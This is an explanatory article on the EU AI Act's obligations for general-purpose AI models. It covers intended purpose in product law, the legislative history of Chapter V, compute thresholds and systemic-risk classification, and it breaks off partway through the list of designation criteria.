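# EU AI Act obligations for general-purpose AI models that lack an intended purpose

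## How EU product law relies on a product's intended purpose

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and imposes transparency duties on some others. Chapter V separately covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

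The high-risk rules are product-safety law and follow a method the EU already applies to goods such as toys and medical devices. The manufacturer states what the product is for, works out what could go wrong in that use and in predictable misuse, and reduces those risks through design, safeguards and warnings. It then demonstrates that the product meets the legal requirements, a step known as conformity assessment. The manufacturer can carry out this step alone for some products, but for others it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to test and certify. Once the product has passed, the manufacturer signs a declaration, affixes the CE marking and may sell the product across the EU.

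All of this depends on the product's stated use. The maker of a hedge trimmer has to show that the machine is safe for cutting hedges, including when the owner leans too far from a ladder, but not that it is safe for cutting sheet metal or safe in general.

### The provider's statement of use

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows which documents establish the provider's intention. In the amended text, the definition refers to the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.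 Because advertising counts, a vendor whose manual rules out recruitment but whose sales team pitches the product to recruiters will find it hard to deny that recruitment is an intended purpose.

Several other definitions in the Act depend on the definition of intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Article 3(13)) is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Performance" (Article 3(18)) is a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a system without an intended purpose would have no performance in the legal sense.

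### The high-risk procedure for a job-screening system

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a vendor that sells a retailer a system for screening job applications. The system's intended purpose is to rank candidates against a set profile of skills for entry-level retail jobs.

The vendor first has to classify the system. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Point 4(a) of that annex lists recruitment, so the vendor's system is high-risk, whereas nearly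 the same software sold to sort customer complaints would not be.

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the provider intends it only for a narrow procedural task or to prepare an assessment. A provider that relies on this exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and software that scores individual applicants almost certainly profiles them.

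The Digital Omnibus also tied the Annex I route more closely to purpose. A component now fulfils a "safety function" only where its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The provider determines that purpose, according to recital 7 in the Official Journal of the European Union. However, under the new Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component regardless of its intended purpose.

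Article 9 then requires the vendor to manage risk throughout the system's life. The vendor must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. One obvious risk here is that the ranking disadvantages women or older applicants. The vendor must then estimate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter ignoring the instructions and rejecting everyone below the cut-off without opening a file. The vendor also updates the analysis with experience from the market. It must adopt measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable.

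The AI Act starts from a system's intended purpose. Read literally, Article 9(2) ties the duty to adopt measures to the risks of intended use. But vendors must also consider misuse when they estimate risks, and the rules on instructions and human oversight cover it too.

The vendor must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Because it knows the task, it can decide, for example, how far shortlisting rates may differ between groups of applicants for shop jobs, and then measure the difference. Article 10 also requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and to reflect the setting in which they will use it.

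The customer receives instructions for use, which under Article 13 must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks. The retailer is the "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell its workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

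The last step before sale is the conformity assessment. *Article 43*, on the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the routes. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law. For all other Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment, the provider alone carries out the assessment, through a procedure called "internal control".

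The job-screening vendor writes the purpose, chooses tests to match and certifies the result, so it has a reason to describe the purpose narrowly. The main checks on this are that the definition of intended purpose also covers sales material, that the vendor must consider misuse, and that national market surveillance authorities can later challenge a wrong classification. The Commission can also extend the notified-body procedure to more of Annex III if self-assessment proves too weak.

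### Changes after the system is on the market

A conformity assessment covers an AI system as it was, and for the purpose it had, when it was assessed. Article 43(4) of the Act therefore requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system merely stays in use with its current deployer. Article 3(23) defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Recital 128 explains that the system counts as a new one after such a change.

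The idea comes from general product law, and CERRE traces it to the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a modified product counts as new if (1) its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, (2) the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen, and (3) someone makes the product available or puts it into service. However, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

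Unlike hedge trimmers, some AI systems keep learning in use, and each adjustment could otherwise require a new assessment. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. The job-screening vendor could, for instance, specify how the ranking may adapt to recruiters' feedback and within what limits. Changes within those limits would need no new assessment, but changes beyond them might.

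CERRE applies the rule to a hypothetical case in which the retailer's HR department starts using the system to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to amount to a substantial modification, because the purpose has changed to another use listed in Annex III and the new data and functions may alter the risks.

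Smaller changes are harder to place:

- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the model regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and predictions change markedly.

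Neither CERRE nor the text of the Act settles these cases. The settings page looks like the easiest, because a vendor that builds a control can hardly call its use unforeseen, at least within the range it tested. The model swap is the hardest, because the stated purpose stays the same while the component that provides most of the product's function is new. Much depends on how broad the vendor's first assessment was. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves room for later updates, while a narrow one shifts the work of reassessment to whoever makes the next change.

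CERRE would keep routine updates outside the rule, perhaps with a periodic check on whether many small changes have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and companies that constantly update software have an interest in keeping routine updates exempt. CERRE's concern is still fair, because a very low threshold would discourage providers from fixing and improving their systems.

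The rule also applies to each system separately. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' surgical risk, and a separate warning system takes those scores as input. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the warning system may then receive scores outside the range its provider validated, which can make it perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

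### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act's treatment of general-purpose AI depends on the distinction between AI systems and AI models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside this working product, and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act does not define "AI model" by itself, but Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. General-purpose AI models have separate rules because only systems have an intended purpose under the Act, and these models have no equivalent.

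If the job-screening vendor builds its product on another developer's language model, that developer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The vendor is a "downstream provider" (Article 3(68)), meaning a provider of an AI system that integrates a model. It is also the provider of a high-risk system because of the purpose it has chosen. The retailer remains the deployer. One company can hold more than one of these roles. For example, a developer that sells a chatbot running on its own model is both a model provider and a downstream provider.

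Under Article 25, a retailer that substantially modifies the high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the provider's obligations. The vendor stops being the provider of that system but must help with documentation, known limitations and technical access. The same article applies to anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. In CERRE's example, a company licenses a general-purpose chat system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chat system's purpose, even though it has not altered the system itself.

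The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers can voluntarily use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) to show that they comply with the rules for these models.

### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus changed the timetable. The main dates below come from Articles 111 and 113 as they appear in the Official Journal of the European Union and in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces in part.

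| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (Chapter V) |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including the Commission's power to fine model providers (Article 101) |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
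| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

The high-risk rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. Recital 40 of the Omnibus attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to member states' lateness in setting up their authorities. The duties for general-purpose models, the newer idea in EU product law, have applied since August 2025 and been enforceable since August 2026, but the older, purpose-based procedure that the job-screening vendor must follow will not apply for another year.

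If a vendor sells the first unit of a high-risk system before 2 December 2027, Article 111(2) exempts that type of system, including units sold later, from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

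## Why the legislators wrote separate rules for general-purpose models

The developer of a large language model can explain in detail how it built the model but can say very little about what the model is for, because customers use the same model to translate menus, write software and rank job applicants, and they think of many of these uses only after its release. The procedure for high-risk systems relies on a stated use at almost every step, so the legislators could not simply apply it to such models. They needed more than two and a half years and several quite different drafts to agree on separate rules.

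### What is missing when there is no stated use

Classification is the first step to fail for general-purpose models, because Annex III lists uses, and a model with hundreds of possible uses fits either every entry or none. Classifying a model as high-risk because someone might use it to rank job applicants would apply the recruitment rules to a model that most customers use for drafting emails. But if classification depended on the developer's own description, a model described without any sensitive use would escape the rules even if a job-screening vendor had built its product on it.

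Testing is no easier. The job-screening vendor could set its thresholds in advance because it knew the job and the applicants, but the model's developer knows neither. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that the accuracy the Act requires of a high-risk system depends on its intended purpose. They also infer from the Blue Guide that a provider is responsible only for uses it can reasonably foresee. That limit keeps the list of tests for a hedge trimmer short, but it excludes very little for a language model because almost any task involving text is foreseeable.

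A regulator would also struggle to judge later changes. A modification to a high-risk system is substantial if it departs from what the provider originally assessed. Suppose a developer retrains its model to write better code, and the new version is also better at finding security flaws in other people's software. The developer never declared a purpose, so nobody can tell whether the new ability falls outside it, and the regulator would have to treat either every update or no update as substantial.

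Finally, the company that chooses a use often cannot inspect the model. The job-screening vendor typically reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that sends text to the developer's servers and returns an answer. The vendor can measure the rankings it gets back, but it cannot examine the training data, retrain the model or stop the developer from replacing it. The high-risk rules still hold the vendor responsible for the quality of the training data.

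Negotiators considered four approaches, each of which appeared in the drafts at some point: treating general-purpose AI as high-risk, letting providers exclude high-risk uses, regulating only the applications, and regulating models by their capabilities.

### The 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. The legislators added them later, as Veale and Quintais (2026) note in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Recital 60 of the proposal came closest, naming suppliers of "pre-trained models" among the third parties that should cooperate, as appropriate, with providers and users (reprinted in European Parliament, 2023). Recitals explain a law but create no duties, so a vendor that needed test results from its model's developer would have had to negotiate for them.

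Under Article 28 of the same proposal, anyone who modified the intended purpose of a high-risk system took over the provider's obligations. Responsibility therefore passed along the supply chain to whoever had last chosen the purpose. This arrangement works well when each company can inspect the inner workings of what it buys, or when the component is simple enough to test from the outside.

National governments began working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. In May 2022 their officials were already discussing a French draft on general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The member states' finished text is dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, describes how the release turned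 the negotiations towards "foundation models", which is true of Parliament's text.

### The Council's text of 2022

The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, set out its negotiating position in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). A new Title IA covered general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that the provider intends to perform generally applicable functions such as speech recognition, question answering or translation. A system that customers might use as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements. The provider would carry out the conformity assessment itself, keep the technical documentation for ten years and give downstream providers the information they needed to comply.

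Article 4b(6) dealt with the missing purpose by requiring providers to read any reference to "intended purpose" in the high-risk rules as a reference to possible use as a high-risk system or as a component of one.

There is a good argument for applying the high-risk requirements to developers of general-purpose models. A flaw in a widely used model recurs in every product built on it, and the developer can correct it once, with more staff and data than most of its customers have. The requirements also already existed, so the legislators would not have had to write a second set of rules.

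But the substitution does not make the work more manageable. A developer would have had to analyse the risks of recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, border control and everything else in Annex III. Each use affects different people and has different acceptable errors, and the developer would not know which customers planned any of them. The governments evidently saw this problem, because they wanted the requirements to apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems. The Commission would do this through implementing acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under the control of member states. It would first have to consult and carry out an impact assessment, and it would have to adopt the rules within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. The Council of the European Union chose this instrument partly so that member states would keep the final say.

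The Council had in effect decided that requirements should apply without deciding what they were. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that such a central question should be settled in the legislative process because of its consequences for companies. An industry group has its own reasons to resist new duties, but this objection was sound, because no developer could have estimated its costs from the Council's text.

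### Excluding high-risk uses by contract

Article 4c of the Council's text exempted providers from all of these duties if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information.

This fits well with product law, under which manufacturers have always been able to limit what a product is for. A small developer with no interest in recruitment or policing could exclude those uses and avoid the cost of testing for them. Customers can also see from a clear exclusion that they take on the provider's responsibilities if they use the system for an excluded purpose.

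However, adding an exclusion to the terms of use does not change the software, and a model that could rank applicants before can rank them just as well afterwards. If the large developers had all added one, the work would have fallen back on downstream providers, who would also have lost their right to information. The duty to cooperate with them was part of the article that no longer applied once a developer had made the exclusion.

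The Council tried to prevent this by requiring providers to make the exclusion in good faith and to act against misuse they detected. The exclusion was also invalid if the provider had sufficient reason to think that the system might be misused. But the provider of a popular chatbot almost always has some reason to expect misuse, so nearly every provider or almost none could have used the exclusion, depending on how strictly the authorities read that condition.

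A year later, the draft compromise in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) went further. According to a footnote, a provider that wanted to exclude high-risk uses would have to prevent them by technical means, such as refusing certain prompts, as well as excluding them in the manual. Such uses would still be hard to block, because a request to read ten CVs and pick the best three looks much like ordinary office work.

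A small part of the idea remains in Article 25(2) of the final Act. A provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its AI system into a high-risk system does not have to hand over documentation to a company that does so. But a provider of a general-purpose AI model cannot avoid the obligations in Chapter V by excluding high-risk uses.

### Parliament's text of 2023

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the procedure, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament regulated the underlying model before anyone had built it into a system, whereas the Council had regulated systems. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes Parliament's definition, which describes a foundation model as "trained on broad data at scale", designed for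 generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

Under the new Article 28b, the provider of any foundation model would have had to do the following before release:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove
- use only datasets subject to appropriate governance, including checks for bias
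- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, tested with independent experts
- supply documentation and instructions that let downstream providers comply
- set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

Developers of generative AI would also have had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

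The European Parliament's draft was the first that did not depend on an intended purpose. Its risk assessment started from the interests that the law protects, not from a use the provider had named. Parliament gave its reasons in recitals 60e to 60h. Developers train these models for many tasks, and the models can also perform tasks they were not specifically trained for. Downstream providers have no control over a model's development, and Parliament thought this imbalance of power called for a fairer division of responsibility. It did not trust contracts to correct the imbalance, so a separate Article 28a would have made unfair terms unenforceable when a supplier had imposed them on a small company.

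Parliament explicitly declined to classify foundation models as high-risk. One reason, given in recital 60h, was that expertise in conformity assessment for such models was lacking and methods for outside auditing were still being developed. Parliament therefore relied on developers' internal assessments, with help from independent evaluators.

The text had two weaknesses. Testers would have had no clearer point at which to stop looking for "reasonably foreseeable risks" to democracy than for "possible high-risk uses". The text also imposed the same duties on every provider, so a start-up that released a modest open-source model would have owed the same risk assessment, quality management and registration as OpenAI.

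### The dispute over self-regulation

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on a single text in closed negotiations known as trilogues. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that in November 2023 the three countries, the largest member states, pushed for codes of conduct for foundation models, with no sanctions at first, instead of prescriptive obligations. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) described the codes as an interim solution that would avoid writing untested norms into law. Developers would have published model cards, short documents with information about each model. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the rules would have bound only companies that signed up.

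The three governments also made an argument of principle, writing in their paper that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (quoted by TechInformed, citing Reuters). On this view, the inherent risks lie in applications. A model that is harmless in a translation tool may be harmful in a recruitment tool, and only the company building the tool knows which it is making. Parliament itself had conceded that methods for auditing models were immature. France and Germany also had commercial interests, since each had a domestic developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that stood to gain from lighter rules.

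The argument is convincing for harms that pass through a regulated application, because the law can hold a vendor responsible if, for example, its job-screening product discriminates. The argument is much weaker where no such application exists. Someone who uses a general chatbot to plan a cyberattack or learn how to culture a pathogen is not operating a recruitment system or any other system listed in Annex III. If the Act had regulated only applications, it would not have required anyone to check beforehand whether the model could give that help.

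Even for recruitment, making a vendor responsible is of limited use if the vendor cannot get information from its supplier. A voluntary code might have solved this problem, but a developer unwilling to share information could have declined to sign it.

### The two-tier compromise

On 28 November 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, sent the other governments a compromise. In its covering note, the Council said that the two institutions had targeted different parts of the supply chain but shared the same concerns. The draft regulated "general-purpose AI models" in two tiers.

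In the first tier, every provider would have to evaluate its model, keep technical documentation, inform downstream providers, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training content and make AI-generated output detectable. In the second tier, providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against attack.

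The draft also included the codes of practice that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but as a way to show compliance with the law rather than a substitute for it. A provider could follow a code that the Commission had approved. Otherwise, it had to demonstrate other adequate means of meeting the same legal duties.

The draft also directly stated why capability should matter. It defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities, "as outputs may not be known and understood" when the developer builds and releases it. The final definition dropped this clause, but recital 111 keeps the idea that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market.

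The *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), dated 6 December, added the words "significant generality" to the definition of a general-purpose AI model. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

The final Chapter V is lighter than the November draft in some respects and stricter in others. The separate duty to evaluate a model now applies only to systemic-risk models, although every provider must document its evaluation results. The duty to mark AI-generated content moved to Article 50, which covers AI systems. The final text also dropped the draft's version of the Council's 2022 rule, which would have applied adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose. But the compute threshold for presuming high-impact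 capabilities fell to a tenth of the draft figure, which brought more models into the systemic-risk tier.

### The reasons in the recitals

*Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says the law should define general-purpose AI models clearly and distinguish them from AI systems to provide legal certainty. A model provider's duties continue after someone has built the model into a system. Under Recital 100, a system built on such a model is itself a "general-purpose AI system" if it can serve a variety of purposes. Recitals 98 and 99 give examples of what counts as general, chiefly large generative models.

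Recital 101 explains the reasons for the first tier. Providers of general-purpose models have a particular responsibility because many downstream products may depend on one model, and the companies that make those products need to understand the model to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. The first tier therefore emphasizes documentation. It requires the developer to give the job-screening vendor the information it lacks about the model, but leaves the vendor to assess the risks of using the model in recruitment.

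The second tier instead addresses systemic risks, which, according to *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, increase with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise at any point in its life. According to Recitals 111 to 113, which explain the classification, developers allocate computing power well before training, so they can tell early whether a model will cross the threshold and notify the Commission. Early notice matters most for open-source releases, because safeguards are harder to impose once anyone can download the model. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model itself.

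Recitals 114 and 115 state that the provider of a model with systemic risk should evaluate the model before its first release, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. The provider should then keep assessing risks throughout the model's life and protect the model from theft and accidental leaks. Recital 97 adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations because they could cause significant harm. Other models are exempt when their use is purely internal and does not affect people's rights.

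Capability is a practical criterion because a developer can measure it, at least in part, before any customer has chosen a use. A model that can find exploitable flaws in software has that ability whether a bank uses it to check its own code or a criminal uses it to attack the bank. The developer is also the only company that can change the model itself.

The drawback is that capability is only loosely connected to harm. A very capable model available only to a few vetted laboratories may do less damage than a mediocre one that half of Europe's recruiters rely on. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission also consider a model's reach. But the provider of a biased model below the second tier has mainly documentation and copyright duties. The vendor has to deal with the bias, under high-risk rules that do not yet apply.

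### Does Chapter V abandon the risk-based approach?

The Act's basic principle is that duties should match the risk a use creates. Critics say Chapter V breaks with this principle by regulating a technology rather than its uses. Carey argues that classifying models only by whether they have systemic risk, when AI systems are sorted into graded tiers, gives up proportionality in favour of a blanket approach.

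A system on the Annex III list is either high-risk or not, and much of the grading happens afterwards, when its provider decides which measures the risks require. Chapter V works in a similar way. The systemic-risk threshold only determines which providers have to do the analysis. Under Article 56, codes of practice must make the assessment and management of systemic risks proportionate to their severity and probability, so a systemic-risk model with a dangerous ability in biology needs stronger safeguards in that area than one without it.

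EU law already used this method. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) compares Chapter V with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That act requires very large platforms to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. Platforms qualify because of their number of users, not because of a declared risky purpose. The paper treats the two laws as a distinct form of risk-based regulation, with the important difference that a model can create systemic risk through its capabilities even if it has few customers.

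The objection is stronger against the first tier. A developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training content even if nobody can identify a serious risk. The legislators could have justified those duties by the needs of downstream providers and copyright holders, without mentioning risk. The duties are also fairly modest, which makes the departure from principle easier to accept.

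Carey's criticism of the gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems is stronger. Suppose a company builds an autonomous agent on someone else's systemic-risk model, gives it access to payment accounts and servers, and sells it for a purpose that is not on the Annex III list. The model's developer must consider how others may use its model, but it may never learn of this product. The company knows the product but has no high-risk duties, because the product's stated purpose does not trigger them. Parliament and the Council wrote Chapter V because purpose was a poor guide to the risks of models, but they kept purpose as the main test for the systems that people build with them.

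## Which models are covered and which count as carrying systemic risk

A developer must classify its model in two steps to determine which duties apply under Chapter V. It first decides whether the model is general-purpose, which puts it in the first tier, and then whether the model also carries systemic risk, which puts it in the second. A model that is not general-purpose falls in neither tier, however dangerous it may be.

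### What makes a model general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be integrated into many systems, however the provider supplies it. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data through self-supervision as a typical case, not a requirement. In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting missing parts of its data instead of studying examples that people have labelled. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

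A developer can't measure a model against these criteria, because the Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them to be competent. Recital 98 is a little more specific. It states that a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training) should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data through self-supervision.

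The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), approved two weeks before the duties began to apply, offer a simpler check. The Commission thought it infeasible to list the tasks a general model must perform, so it chose an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

- The model's training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
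- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

For most large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to correct the model afterwards. By this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters crosses 10²³ FLOP after about 2 trillion tokens. That is a low threshold, since five of the eight small models the Commission used to set it had trained on at least 10 trillion tokens.

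The consultation draft proposed an even lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, as shown in *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission explains that several of its original reference models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and that it decided these models were not representative of those the Act should cover.

The second part of the criterion rests on the view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and so gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output. The European Commission treats the criterion only as a starting point. Its examples include models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that can only transcribe speech, read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs from lyrics. These models meet the criterion but are not general-purpose, because each does a narrow set of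 tasks. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather neither meet the criterion nor count as general-purpose. In exceptional cases, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

A developer makes this first decision alone and does not have to notify anyone of it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that departs from them should be prepared to explain why.

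The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they place a model on the EU market, including inside their own chatbot or app. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU, the developer is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. Excluding particular uses is not enough. If the developer has excluded the EU, the customer becomes the model's provider, even though it did not train the model.

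### What systemic risk means

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies and people who use its products. Bias in a job-screening product is not a systemic risk under this definition if a much weaker model would produce the same bias, even if it harms many applicants.

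Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission interprets this as being among the most advanced models, whereas a strict reading would cover only the best model at the time and any that equal it. The Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The standard for high-impact capabilities changes over time, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to meet it if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for treating a model as general-purpose.

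For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is well over the threshold. The guidelines also allow developers to estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. At the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, the same training run would take 20,000 chips about six weeks.

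Neither threshold appears to have changed since July 2025. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the Commission's help site for the Act, includes the Digital Omnibus amendments and still sets the presumption at 10²⁵. The Commission can change this figure or add benchmarks (standard tests of ability) by delegated act, a rule that adjusts technical parts of a law without a full legislative procedure.

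### Counting the compute and notifying the Commission

Developers must count cumulative compute towards the systemic-risk threshold. In principle, this covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. Estimates must be accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement, so it may be unclear whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it.

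A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10²⁵. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking its compute, since later training can take the model above it.

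The AI Office has begun to check whether companies have done this work, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for both generality and systemic risk.

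### Rebutting the presumption

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, in its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the provider must supply the evidence. The most promising argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, before training ends, with forecasts based on smaller models. The European Commission also recommends including details of the architecture, data and expected tools. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose training compute is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance than one at 3.6 × 10²⁵.

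A provider can instead concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the obvious argument, that safeguards have made the model safe. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens still counts as a systemic-risk model, and the refusals count only as part of the provider's later work to reduce the risk. This seems right, because otherwise a provider could avoid the duty to test its safeguards by asserting that they work.

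The duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* contains no deadline for the Commission's decision. A provider with a good case may therefore have to do much of the required work anyway. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

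Under Article 52, a provider can present these arguments only with its notification, and only models that the Commission has individually designated can be reassessed later. The article therefore gives a provider no procedure for leaving the tier if its model was among the most advanced when notified but has since fallen far behind.

### Designation by the Commission

Compute alone would miss some models, so the Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists seven criteria for this decision:

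- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use
- the types of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
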